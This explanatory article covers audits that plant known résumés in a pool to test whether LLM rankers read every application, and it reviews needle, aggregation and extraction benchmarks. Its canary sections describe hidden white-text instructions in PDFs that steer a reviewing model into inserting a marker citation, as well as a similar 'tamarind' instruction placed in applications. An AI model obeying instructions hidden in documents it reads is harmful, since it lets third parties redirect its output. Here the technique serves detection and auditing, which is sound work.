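# Planted-candidate audits: testing whether a ranker inspects every item

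## How a shortlist can look complete when candidates went unread

A planted-candidate audit tests whether systems that pick the best few items from a large set inspect every item they receive. The auditor inserts some items whose correct treatment they already know, and counts how often the system gets them wrong. Most of these systems are large language models, which can take in a job advert and a pile of résumés and return a ranking. Most of the published evidence comes from hiring and document search.

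A recruiter with one vacancy might receive 200 applications and use a system that returns ten names. HR Dive, citing the recruiting-software firm Employ, put the average at 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before, and Fortune (2026) reported about 254 per advert on the hiring platform Greenhouse. Few recruiters will read the 190 rejected applications to check the ten. Yet only 21% of surveyed recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified people, according to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026).

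A *ranker* is any system that orders a set of items or picks a shortlist from it, including any filters that run before the model. A *candidate* is one item in the set, such as a job applicant, document, product or file. A *planted candidate*, or *plant*, is an item that the auditor inserts because they already know how the ranker should treat it.

### Three rankers, one plausible shortlist

Suppose one ranker reads all 200 applications carefully. Another reads 120 just as carefully and stops. A third picks the ten applications that share the most words with the advert, without really reading any of them.

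If the applications arrive in random order, the ranker that stops at 120 will have read, on average, six of the ten best, and there is a 40% chance that the best applicant of all is among the 80 it didn't read. It fills the other four places with the next best people it read. In a random sample of 120 out of 200, the candidate who comes *j*-th has an expected overall rank of *j* × 201/121, so the tenth person on this shortlist ranks about 17th in the whole pool. A recruiter who interviews these ten will find them all strong and have no reason to complain.

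The keyword shortlist is harder to quantify, but Arat and Sefer (2026) offer a rough guide in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*. They gave the same sets of eight news articles to three language models and to BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the query words it contains. They then compared the top threes, dividing the number of articles in both lists by the number in either. The overlap between BM25 and the models averaged 0.37 to 0.48, where two shared articles out of three would give 0.5 and a random order scored about 0.26. The lists differ, but a recruiter has only one and can't compare them. A keyword shortlist for an accounting job will also look reasonable, because good accountants tend to use the words in adverts for accountants and so the list will be full of accountants.

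Asking the ranker to explain its choices doesn't help much, because it can give true and sensible reasons for all ten names on the shortlist without having read any of the other candidates.

### How language models rank a list

What a ranker can skip depends partly on how it ranks. In *pointwise* ranking, the model scores each candidate separately, so 200 applications take 200 calls. In *pairwise* ranking, the model sees two candidates at a time and picks the better one. Comparing every pair among 200 would take 19,900 calls, though a sorting procedure reduces that to about 1,500. In *listwise* ranking, the model gets many numbered candidates in one prompt and returns the numbers in order, such as 4 > 2 > 1. Hiring systems can use any of these. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested six formats on résumés: four that judge one résumé at a time (shortlist or reject, a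 grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications), one that compares pairs, and one that ranks four résumés together.

Listwise ranking soon runs into the limit on how much text a model can take at once. Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, got round this with a *sliding window*, which became the usual method. It starts from a list already put in rough order by a method that needs less computation, so search engineers call it *reranking*. The model first orders the last 20 candidates. The window then moves ten places towards the front, and the model orders the ten best from the previous round together with ten new ones. With 200 applications, the windows cover places 181 to 200, then 171 to 190, and so on down to 1 to 20, which makes 19 rounds. One pass settles only the top ten places. By the formula in *RankLLM* (2025), which describes a software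 package for this kind of ranking, a complete sort of the 200 would need 20 passes.

Every candidate enters at least one prompt under this scheme, but some need far more luck than others. A strong applicant who starts in place 195 has to finish in the top half of the window 19 times in a row. If each round independently goes right 98% of the time, that applicant has a 0.98¹⁹, or about 68%, chance of reaching the top ten. An equally strong applicant who starts in place 5 has to get through only one round. *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) shows something like this happening. It compares the places of relevant passages before and after a listwise pass, and many stayed "trapped" near where they began, moving up only within one window or the next. The method also depends heavily on the starting order. When Sun and colleagues shuffled that order, gpt-3.5-turbo's score for the quality of its top ten fell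 from 65.80 to 25.17 out of 100.

Newer models can often take the whole list at once. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, put all the remaining candidates into every prompt and asked for the best and the worst, which ranks 100 candidates in 50 calls. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongRanker*, ranked 100 documents in a single call and also tried 200. These methods remove the windows, but they don't guarantee that the model reads every candidate.

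### Where a candidate can drop out

A candidate counts as *inspected* when its decisive content (the facts that ought to settle its place) reached the ranker and affected the ranker's judgement. A candidate can fail either condition at several points in the process.

Many pipelines run a fast, simple filter before the model, and the model never receives what the filter removes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the first search limits how well their ranker can perform. In hiring, Axios describes résumé filters that match keywords and can stop an application from reaching a human. A filter can process every word of a surgeon's application without inspecting it in the sense that matters. Rejecting the surgeon for having no licence would count as inspection, but rejecting them for writing "operated on" where the advert had "surgical experience" would not.

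Length limits can also leave résumés unread. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise takes up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text into its working context, where a token is roughly three quarters of an English word. If a single document is longer, it takes the first 110,000 tokens and sends the rest only to a search index. If a recruiter merges 200 résumés of 900 tokens each into one document, the total is 180,000 tokens, and only the first 122 résumés fit in the context. The model gets text from the other 78 only if a search retrieves it. Uploading the résumés separately runs into a different limit. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* gives a limit of 80 files every three hours, so 200 résumés take three batches, and a recruiter who forgets the last batch gets a shortlist from only 160.

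A ranker can also receive only part of each candidate's text. Zhou and colleagues trim every document to 150 tokens, which removes little from a short search passage. Trimming a résumé to that length might leave only the name, the address and half of the latest job. The ranker then has some text from all 200 applicants but may still have inspected hardly any of them.

An *agent*, a model that works by calling tools such as a file reader, may leave some files unopened. According to its documentation, GC AI, an assistant for company lawyers, searches the attached files and reads only the portions it needs for each answer. This design suits a question about one clause in a contract, but is poorly suited to a request to rank all the files.

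A candidate's full text can also be in the prompt and have no effect. *JointRank* (2025) gave gpt-4.1-mini 1,000 shuffled passages at once, and the model ranked them much worse, even though it was chosen for its strength at finding particular items in long texts. The model is small and now old, and the length at which this problem starts has probably grown since.

Sometimes the model leaves candidates out of its answer. Over 97 queries, Sun and colleagues counted 280 missing passages with text-davinci-003, 153 with gpt-3.5-turbo and one with GPT-4. These omissions were not visible in the final rankings, because the software appended the missing passages at the end in their original order. Similarly, the code behind *Likert or Not* (2025) gives a missing document the last rank and a score of zero, and Li and colleagues fall back on the original keyword ranking when they cannot parse the model's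 answer. These are sensible ways to keep a benchmark running, but they would give an applicant a rank that isn't based on any judgement of the application.

Telling the model to read every candidate doesn't solve this problem either. The prompt in *ConFit v3* (2026), a résumé-matching system, tells the model to "analyze EACH resume briefly" and then answer with only the order, which doesn't show whether the model analyzed them all.

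For this audit, it is more useful to count a candidate as read only if their qualifications affected the ranking than to count everyone whose text entered the model. An applicant whose qualifications had no effect is no better off than one whose file was never opened, and a recruiter looking at the shortlist cannot tell the two apart.

Misjudgement is a different failure, in which the ranker reads the decisive content and still gets the answer wrong. Roy and colleagues had models read one résumé at a time and mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. When required qualifications were missing, detection rates ranged from 26% (MiniMax-M3) to 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), and other résumés in the prompt couldn't have caused the misses. Removing three required qualifications from a backend engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, so the change affected its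 scoring, yet the model still shortlisted every version. An audit that doesn't separate misjudged candidates from unread ones will lead people to fix the wrong thing. Misjudgement calls for a better model or a clearer rule, whereas a filter, a length limit, an unopened file or an overloaded prompt calls for a change in how candidates reach the model.

### Why accuracy scores leave the question open

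It would be natural to think that a ranker with a high benchmark score must be reading its candidates. The usual score is nDCG@10, which looks only at the first ten places. In its simplest form it adds up

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where *rel*ᵢ is the relevance label of the item in place *i*, and divides the sum by the highest value that any ordering could have reached. Say 30 of the 200 applicants are suitable and carry the label 1, and everyone else carries 0. The ranker that stopped at 120 has seen about 18 of the 30. It puts ten of those on top and scores a perfect 1.0, with 80 applications unread. Zhou and colleagues concede, about their own evaluation, that scoring the top ten is not enough to assess a ranking of the whole set.

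The labels are also incomplete. Nobody can judge every document against every query, so benchmark builders use *pooling*, which means they label only the top results from several search systems and treat everything else as not relevant. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, tested the effect of this on a collection of 63,650 passages from maternal-health guidelines. The first pool took the top ten results from each of three systems. When Ren judged a wider pool for 100 of the queries, the first pool contained only about half of the relevant passages then known, so the rest had been treated as not relevant. Ren widened the pool for the released version, which fixed most of this problem.

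Missing labels of this kind can lower the score of a ranker that finds relevant documents its predecessors missed. The models in *Rank1* (2025) at first scored worse than older ones on a standard test, partly because so many of the documents in their top tens were unlabelled. After the researchers labelled those documents, 86.8% of the ones from the 14-billion-parameter Rank1 model proved relevant, and the new models generally scored higher than the older ones. The size of the effect varies by collection. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) simulated it by discarding the labels that only one family of search systems had contributed. The largest drop in nDCG@10 was 0.055 on a set of COVID research papers and a negligible 0.008 on a set of general questions.

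When candidates go unread, the worrying error is a score that is too high. If nobody labelled a strong candidate, overlooking it does not lower the ranker's score. Candidates lost by the first filter can also go uncounted. On one medical collection, Li and colleagues averaged results over 308 queries and left out fifteen others for which keyword search had returned no documents. The problem is worse in hiring than in search, because an employer rarely has labels for any of the 190 people it turned away.

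### Planting candidates with a known answer

Castleman and Shen (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, identify the lack of résumés with a known correct order as an obstacle to outside testing, so they construct résumés in which one is better than another by design. A planted-candidate audit uses the same approach to test whether a ranker reads every application. The auditor writes applications that clearly should or should not be shortlisted, places them at chosen points among the real ones, runs the ranker and checks where they ended up. A *strong plant* is so well qualified that any ranker that read it properly would shortlist it. A *defective plant* looks just as good but contains a fact that rules it out, such as an expired licence for a job that requires a current one. The ranker scores a *hit* when it shortlists a strong plant or leaves a defective one off the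 shortlist, and a *miss* when it does the opposite. The *hit rate*, *h*, is the share of plants that it treats correctly, and the *miss rate* is 1 − *h*. Neither rate shows how many candidates went unread, because a ranker can read a plant and misjudge it, and a defective plant that it never opened stays off the shortlist anyway. But if the auditor adds one strong plant at a time, at random places, over many runs, the ranker that reads everything should shortlist nearly all of them, the one that stops at 120 should shortlist about 60%, and the keyword matcher should shortlist those that happen to repeat the words of the advert.

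## What needle-in-a-haystack tests and canary documents can show

Two other tests also hide something known in a large body of text, and both take less work than a planted-candidate audit. A *needle-in-a-haystack test* hides a fact and then asks the model for it. A *canary document* carries a mark that should appear in the output of any system that took the document in. Passing these tests doesn't show that a model will weigh all 200 applications a recruiter gives it, and harder versions of the needle test help explain why.

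### How a needle test works

Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023. The tester inserts one unrelated sentence, the needle, into a long text, the haystack, at a chosen depth, such as 30% of the way through. Kamradt used essays by Paul Graham as the haystack. The model gets the whole text and a question that only the needle answers, and the tester marks its answer right or wrong. The tester repeats this with different needle depths and text lengths, then plots the results on a grid of length against depth. A weak spot, such as the middle of very long texts, appears as a patch of failures.

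In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested four models at ten text lengths and ten needle depths, with two wordings of the prompt, for a total of 200 quizzes per model. The haystack was Balzac's novels, and the needles were invented facts about the characters, so no model could answer from its training. With the plain wording, DeepSeek-v3.2-chat found 99.4% of the facts across all lengths and depths, Gemini-2.5-flash found 98.4%, and Claude-4.5-haiku found 78.7%. Claude-4.5-haiku found only 68.0% when the text filled its whole window of 175,000 tokens.

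The second wording included an instruction to say so if the text didn't contain the answer. At full length, this cut ChatGPT-5-mini's score from 89.0% to 72.0%, although the text contained the facts both times. With the less cautious wording, the same model could report some of the facts it missed here, so a miss in a needle test doesn't prove that the fact never reached the model.

Later tests examined the position of the relevant item and harder kinds of search. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, tested models on questions about sets of documents. Accuracy was highest when the relevant item was at the very beginning or end and dropped noticeably in between, as Kutomanov (2026) recounts in *Instruction Capacity*. RULER, a 2024 benchmark, added tasks with several needles, chains of references and word counts. Almost all of the 17 models tested found a single needle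 without error. All 17 had claimed context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half performed satisfactorily on the full set of tasks at that length.

Strong models have since come close to perfect scores. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the 13 RULER tasks, eight of which are needle searches, at six lengths from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. The average score stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. The samples were small, at 65 problems per length, but Sandlund also describes the benchmark as largely saturated for the leading models. The 200 merged résumés in the earlier example total 180,000 tokens, well within this range, so a good recent model should have little trouble finding one odd sentence in them.

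### Needles that look like the hay

A needle is easiest to find when it shares words with the question. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removed the shared words. One of its needles mentions that a character lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. According to Kutomanov, the 13 models tested did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens 11 of them were less than half as accurate as they had been on the short texts. GPT-4o did better than most, but its accuracy still dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%.

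NoLiMa tests general knowledge along with search. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tried to isolate the effect of length. They tested 18 models at eight text lengths, with the needle at eleven depths. For each question they wrote eight needles, some closer to its wording than others, and checked that the haystack held no other answer. In short texts, the better models found even the needles worded less like the question. As the text grew, scores for those needles fell faster than scores for close matches. The needle and the question hadn't changed, so the extra text must have caused the drop. The needle's depth made no notable difference.

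They also added *distractors*, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. If the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered the scores, and four lowered them further. The drop was larger in longer texts. When the models failed, Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. The three researchers work for Chroma, which makes retrieval software and benefits from doubts about long prompts, but they published their code, so anyone can rerun the tests.

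In practice, the text around the needle often comes from a search system. In *Haystack Engineering*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) filled their haystacks with the wrong Wikipedia articles that real search systems had ranked highest for each question. Systems that search by meaning supplied harder distractors than keyword search did.

Applications for one job are closer to these haystacks than to Kamradt's. Nearly every applicant describes a similar career in similar words, and a filter that removes the obvious mismatches leaves the near misses. An advert may ask for experience of leading clinical teams, while the best applicant writes about running the night shift on a cardiac ward. Finding a stray sentence about sandwiches among 200 résumés is very weak evidence that a model would find that applicant.

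### Noticing what is missing

Some of the most important facts about an application concern what it leaves out. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested how well models notice gaps. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and lists of code changes, then gave the model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list the missing lines. They scored answers with *F1*, which is high only if the model names most of the missing lines and few others.

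The texts were short, averaging 5,000 tokens for the two versions together. The best of 14 models, Gemini-2.5-flash, averaged only 71.2%, and no model scored above 40.0% on the code. In a control, the researchers left the text intact and inserted foreign lines at the same rate. Three models that had scored between 30.2% and 73.5% on missing lines of poetry found about 99.5% of the inserted lines. The models could evidently handle texts of this length, so they must have had trouble with the gaps themselves.

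Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism they use to pick out relevant text. Attention selects among pieces of text that are present, so it has nothing to select where a line is missing. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a visible placeholder wherever they had deleted a line. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

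A needle test would cover a defect that appears in a résumé's text, such as a licence expiry date of March 2024. But if the résumé never mentions a licence, the model can find the defect only by comparing the application with the advert. The models in the study by Roy and colleagues missed such omissions even when given a single résumé, so passing a needle test is weak evidence that a model will catch them.

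Sileo (2025), in *Attention Overflow*, gave models a list and asked for an item that belonged on it but wasn't there, such as a missing number from a shuffled range or another film to recommend. Once the list reached about 100 items, the leading models of mid-2024 began to suggest items that were already on it, though newer models can probably handle longer lists. To avoid a repeat, a model has to check its suggestion against every entry. Ranking requires similar comparisons, since whether a candidate makes the top ten depends on how they compare with all the others.

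### Questions that need every record

A model can pass a needle test while ignoring 99% of the text. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that prevents this. Its synthetic half consists of long lists of short texts, each with a date and a user number. Each text belongs to a category, such as positive or negative, that the list doesn't show. The questions ask which category is most common, how many texts of one kind a certain user wrote, or whether the mix changed after a certain date. To answer reliably, the model has to classify every relevant text and then add up the results.

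The individual texts are easy. The researchers removed those that two weaker models both got wrong, usually because the official label was a mistake. For answers that are numbers they give partial credit,

$$\text{score} = 0.75^{\,|y-\hat{y}|}$$

where *y* is the true count and *ŷ* the model's. A model that answers 42 when the truth is 40 scores 0.75², or about 0.56.

Most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens. To find out why, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to each record, so the models only had to select and count. Scores for the four models in this experiment rose by 0.79 to 10.9 points. So the models could mostly judge individual records but failed to keep track of all of them. A ranker could likewise grade any one résumé sensibly but lose track of some when it gets 200.

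Some models failed in more obvious ways. On texts of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions, while GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% because it more often replied that the task was impossible. In 64% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output token limit while reasoning and returned nothing. A recruiter would notice these failures, but couldn't tell a wrong count or an incomplete shortlist from a correct one just by looking at it.

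Later models score higher, especially when they work as agents. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists earlier results for GPT-5 on a sample with lengths from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, and Sandlund tested GPT-5.4 on 30 questions per length. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues published the newest scores in *LongHarness Bench* in September 2026. They gave GPT-5.6-sol 50 Oolong questions, first with the whole text in the prompt and then through four *harnesses*, programs that let a model search, open parts of the text, run code or call further copies of itself.

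| Model | Length in tokens | Whole text in prompt | With a coding agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,000 to 4 million | 59% | 72% | *Recursive Agent Harnesses* |
| GPT-5.4 | 10,000 | 72% | not tested | Sandlund |
| GPT-5.4 | 320,000 | 48% | not tested | Sandlund |
| GPT-5.6-sol | about 128,000 | 64% | 74% to 86% | Pham and colleagues |

These percentages don't measure the share of records the model read, because a model can read everything and still miscount, and Sandlund puts the score for guessing at 16% to 23%. Still, GPT-5.4's Oolong score fell by a third between 10,000 and 320,000 tokens, while its RULER score stayed near 0.95, so needle results can't replace a test in which every item matters.

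The harnesses help most when they split the work or use code to count. The best of them on Oolong, mini-swe-agent, was also the cheapest, at $0.22 per question against $0.69 for putting the whole text in the prompt. Sandlund trained a much smaller model to divide a text among copies of itself, none of which could hold more than 8,000 tokens. It roughly matched GPT-5.4 on texts longer than 40,000 tokens. Search alone can lower scores. On the other half of Oolong, which asks about transcripts of role-playing games, Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower with a keyword search tool than with the full transcript.

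One task from Pham and colleagues closely resembles shortlisting. The model gets about 120,000 tokens of documents about 160 people and a query with three to five conditions. It must name exactly the five people who meet all the conditions, while many others meet all but one. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 58% of the time when it had all the documents in its prompt. If its only errors were independent omissions, it would have found each person about 90% of the time (0.58^(1/5)). With the mini-swe-agent harness, its score dropped to 42%, while GLM-5.3's rose from 0% to 66%. Changing a hiring tool's harness can therefore affect the result as much as changing its model, so an audit has to test the combination the employer uses.

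A system could get a perfect score on this test without reading everything about everyone. Pham and colleagues deliberately make one condition rare, so an efficient agent checks it first and ignores the other conditions for anyone who fails it. People rejected this way still count as inspected. An agent picking the ten best of 200 candidates can use this shortcut only if the advert has a strict requirement.

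### Correct answers from an incomplete list

Another way to test whether a system covers a whole document is to ask it to copy everything out. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on extracting the contents of 370 business documents, such as fund holdings and lists of creditors, as structured data. The researchers' company sells LlamaExtract, whose top version came first, so the product comparison deserves some caution. The results for other companies' models are still useful because they separate *precision*, the share of returned values that are right, from *recall*, the share of the document's values the system returned.

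On documents of up to ten pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 88.2% and a recall of 87.7%. On documents of more than 50 pages, most of what it returned was still correct (83.7% precision), but it left out almost three quarters of the values (26.5% recall). On tables of more than 1,000 rows, its F1 score was 1.5%. Coding agents scored far higher, with 87.8% for Claude Code running Opus 4.8 and 78.9% for Codex running GPT-5.5.

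Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to systems that stop early because they can't get through a long document in one pass. Part of it may instead come from output limits, since a model that has to write out thousands of rows can run out of space, while a ranker that returns ten names never will. Recall of 26.5% therefore doesn't mean that the model left 73.5% of the document unread. But a recruiter who checks only a shortlist, like someone who checks only the returned rows, is measuring precision, which can be high even when recall is very low.

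### Canary documents

Unlike these tests, a canary doesn't require asking the model a question. The auditor puts a unique mark in a document, or a harmless instruction to produce one, and checks whether the mark appears in the model's output.

The largest trials have been in scientific peer review, where some reviewers upload a manuscript to a chatbot and submit what it writes. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to catch this. The organisers choose a random mark for each paper, such as a made-up citation with a surname and a year. They then hide an instruction in the PDF, for instance in white text on a white page, that tells a language model to begin its review with that citation. Human readers don't see the instruction, but it is included in the text a model receives from the file. Across several models and ways of hiding the text, the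 fake citation appeared in 98.6% of machine-written reviews on average. More than 94% of the marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them.

Choosing the mark at random protects honest reviewers, because the chance of an accidental match depends only on how many marks were possible. If organisers searched for phrases typical of chatbots instead, a person who naturally writes that way would come under suspicion every time. Rao and colleagues' simplest scheme picks one of 1,200 opening phrases, so there could be about eight accidental matches among 10,000 reviews written by people. The citation scheme has 109,989 possibilities, so the expected number is below 0.1. The researchers found no false positives when they checked their statistical tests on more than 10,000 reviews.

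Conferences adopted the idea in 2026. Nihar Shah, one of the method's inventors, led an effort that put hidden prompts into every paper submitted to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026). ICML requires many authors to review other people's papers. The organisers report in Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because an author serving as a reviewer had broken its rules on language models.

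*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes two ICML policies. The conservative policy prohibited language models altogether, while the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. A canary's mark in a review shows that a model received the paper as input and that some of its output reached the review. That establishes a violation of the conservative policy, but not of the permissive one, because the mark doesn't show whether the model or the reviewer judged the paper.

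The NeurIPS conference also hid prompts in its papers that year, asking for phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer might easily write. One reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four of her papers, so the conference doesn't seem to have drawn a new mark for each paper as Rao and colleagues recommend. Another, Sören Auer, saw the prompts after converting a PDF to a Word document. He thought the authors were trying to cheat and at first rejected the paper.

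That rejection is a reason for caution about putting canaries in job applications. A ranker may also treat a hidden instruction as cheating and mark the applicant down, so the auditor should keep canaries out of the runs that measure where planted candidates rank. In a separate run, the auditor could add an instruction to each of 20 applications telling the model to include a different random word at the end of its answer. Each word that appeared would show that the model had received that part of the file, but not that it had received the rest. A missing word would prove much less, because a well-secured model ignores instructions inside documents.

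### One résumé that passes two tests and fails the third

Suppose a hospital gets 200 applications from pharmacists to run the unit where it prepares sterile medicines. The auditor wrote application 137, which describes someone with a current registration, twelve years in hospital pharmacy and four years in charge of such a unit. No other applicant has run one.

In the first run, the file ends with an instruction for any language model to finish its answer with the word "tamarind". The ranker returns ten names followed by "tamarind", so it processed the end of the file. In the second run, the auditor deletes the instruction and asks which applicant has managed a sterile-medicines unit. The ranker correctly answers number 137. In the third run, the auditor asks only for the ten best applicants. Number 137 isn't among them, and several of the ten have never managed a unit of any kind.

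These results don't contradict each other. The canary only needed one line to reach the model and have an effect. The needle question named the fact that mattered, so the model only had to find the matching words. The shortlist request named no applicant or fact, so the model had to take the requirement from the advert, apply it to 200 files and compare the results, which is closer to Oolong than to a needle test. Number 137's position in the list may also have mattered.

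The needle question can be even more misleading if the ranker is an agent. The agent may have ranked the applicants after opening only the first 60 files. When the auditor asks about sterile medicines, the agent can search for the phrase and open number 137 for the first time. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that the agent had read the file when it made the shortlist. Asking why number 137 wasn't shortlisted has the same problem, because the agent can open the file then, find a weakness and give that as the reason.

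A planted candidate tests the remaining claim, that the ranker considers an application even when nobody has drawn attention to it. If the ranker passes over the planted candidate, number 137 in a pool of 200, it may have read the résumé and misjudged it. The auditor therefore also puts the same candidate in a pool of three. If the ranker picks the candidate there but not from the pool of 200, a misjudgement of the résumé doesn't explain the miss.

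The canary then helps locate the fault. If "tamarind" appears when the model gets the file alone but not when it gets all 200, the auditor should first look for a filter, an upload limit or an unopened file. If the word appears both times, the file is probably reaching the model, and the more likely fault is that the model has too many applications to weigh at once.

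## Building planted candidates whose correct rank is known

If the planted application, number 137, misses the shortlist, the employer can reply that ten other pharmacists were better. An auditor who relied on intuition to write the application can't convincingly rebut this, because even experienced recruiters disagree about résumés. The planted application needs a correct rank that follows from the job advert and that no reasonable person would dispute.

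### The dominance rule

Castleman and Shen avoid such disputes with a *dominance rule*: a candidate who has all of another candidate's relevant qualifications, and at least one more, must rank higher. In symbols,

$$\bigl(f(c)\cap X_j^+\bigr)\supset\bigl(f(c')\cap X_j^+\bigr)\;\Rightarrow\;c\succ_j c'$$

where *f*(*c*) is the set of everything true of candidate *c*, *X*ⱼ⁺ is the set of attributes that matter for job *j*, and *c* ≻ⱼ *c′* means that *c* must rank above *c′*. A companion rule covers ties. Two candidates with the same relevant qualifications are equals, whatever their names or hobbies.

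The rule works because it doesn't depend on how much each qualification is worth. Say one recruiter gives five points for managing a unit and one for teaching, while another does the reverse. They will disagree about a manager who has never taught and a teacher who has never managed, but both will prefer someone who has done both jobs. This holds for any points they choose, as long as every qualification earns a positive number.

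The rule can't order most pairs of real applicants, since each usually has something the other lacks, so the auditor has to write plants rather than look for them in the pool. The rule also assumes that an extra qualification never counts against anyone, which is wrong if a recruiter expects an overqualified applicant to leave within a year. The auditor can mostly avoid this problem by taking the extras from the advert's list of preferred qualifications.

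### From a job advert to a pair of résumés

Castleman and Shen started with 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse, mostly for technology jobs. A language model split each description into required and preferred qualifications. It then wrote a one-page base résumé that met all the requirements and contained no other qualifications.

To make a weaker candidate, the model removed *k* randomly chosen requirements from the base résumé. To make a stronger one, it added *k* preferred qualifications. The researchers used gaps of one, two and three. They told the model to change nothing else, to keep the same number of jobs and to stay within 10% of the original length, so that a ranker couldn't succeed by picking the longer résumé. They repeated the process with two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in case one had quirks that affected the results.

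Nine models then compared the résumés in pairs, in random order, with the job description in the prompt. They could choose either candidate or abstain if the two seemed equal. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model chose the better candidate. Where there are two figures, the lower is for résumés Claude wrote and the higher is for résumés Gemini wrote.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
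|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

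Errors shrink quickly as the gap in qualifications grows. GPT-5 failed on 10% to 17% of pairs that differed by one qualification, although it had only two résumés to read. If a plant had such a small advantage, an auditor would see a similar miss rate even from a ranker that read every application. With a gap of three, the failures fell to 1% or 2%, so a miss rate of 15% would need another explanation. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

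Abstentions made up 93% of errors for the median model. A ranker that must return ten names can't abstain, so if it detects no difference between two candidates, it has to choose on some other basis, such as their order or writing style.

Real résumés were harder. Castleman and Shen took some that people had posted on Reddit, added whatever requirements they lacked, and made stronger and weaker versions in the same way. For software engineers, GPT-5's average across the three gap sizes fell from 94% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 97% to 92%. Plants made from real applications will blend into the pool better, but more of them will probably fail for reasons unrelated to whether the ranker read them.

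### Errors in the answer key

A faulty plant can produce the same audit result as a faulty ranker. Castleman and Shen checked 80 of their pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the opening summary. They also dropped pairs whose texts differed by fewer than 120 characters. These corrections changed no model's score by more than three percentage points. But in an audit with only 20 plants, one bad plant can add five points to the miss rate, so the auditor should read every plant.

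In one of their published examples, the candidate meant to be stronger had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which counted as an error. But the job description asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", and the candidates' backgrounds were otherwise the same, so calling them equal is a defensible answer.

The other example is a pair of product manager résumés. The stronger version gains experience with automation, but the new sentence replaces one about managing suppliers' service agreements and budgets. A recruiter who cares about budgets could reasonably prefer the supposedly weaker candidate. The model that wrote the stronger résumé made this replacement despite instructions to add two qualifications and change nothing else.

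Fixing the facts before anyone writes the résumé is safer. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, began with 102 profiles that listed each invented candidate's skills, experience and achievements. They turned each profile into five résumés with different wording or layout. A program then rejected any résumé that had lost a required fact, gained an unsupported skill or revealed how good the candidate was meant to be. Of the 510 résumés, 505 passed. Such a program can detect that a résumé has left out a budget listed in the profile, but a person is needed to spot a loophole in the requirement itself.

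### From a better pair to a place in the top ten

Dominating one other candidate doesn't guarantee the plant a shortlist place. For a shortlist of ten from a pool of 200 that includes the plant, it must dominate at least 190 of the other 199 candidates, so that at most nine can rank above or level with it.

Roy and colleagues assumed that a résumé with every required qualification should at least reach the next stage. They wrote 14 such résumés and made 15 versions of each, for 210 in all, by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Their assumption is sensible when the ranker decides on each applicant separately, but it fails when, for example, 40 applicants meet the requirements and there are only ten places.

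A strong plant should have every required and every preferred qualification in the advert. The auditor then counts the real applicants who also have all of them. If nine or fewer do, the plant belongs in the top ten under the advert's criteria. If 14 do, a careful ranker could leave the plant out of the top ten without making a mistake.

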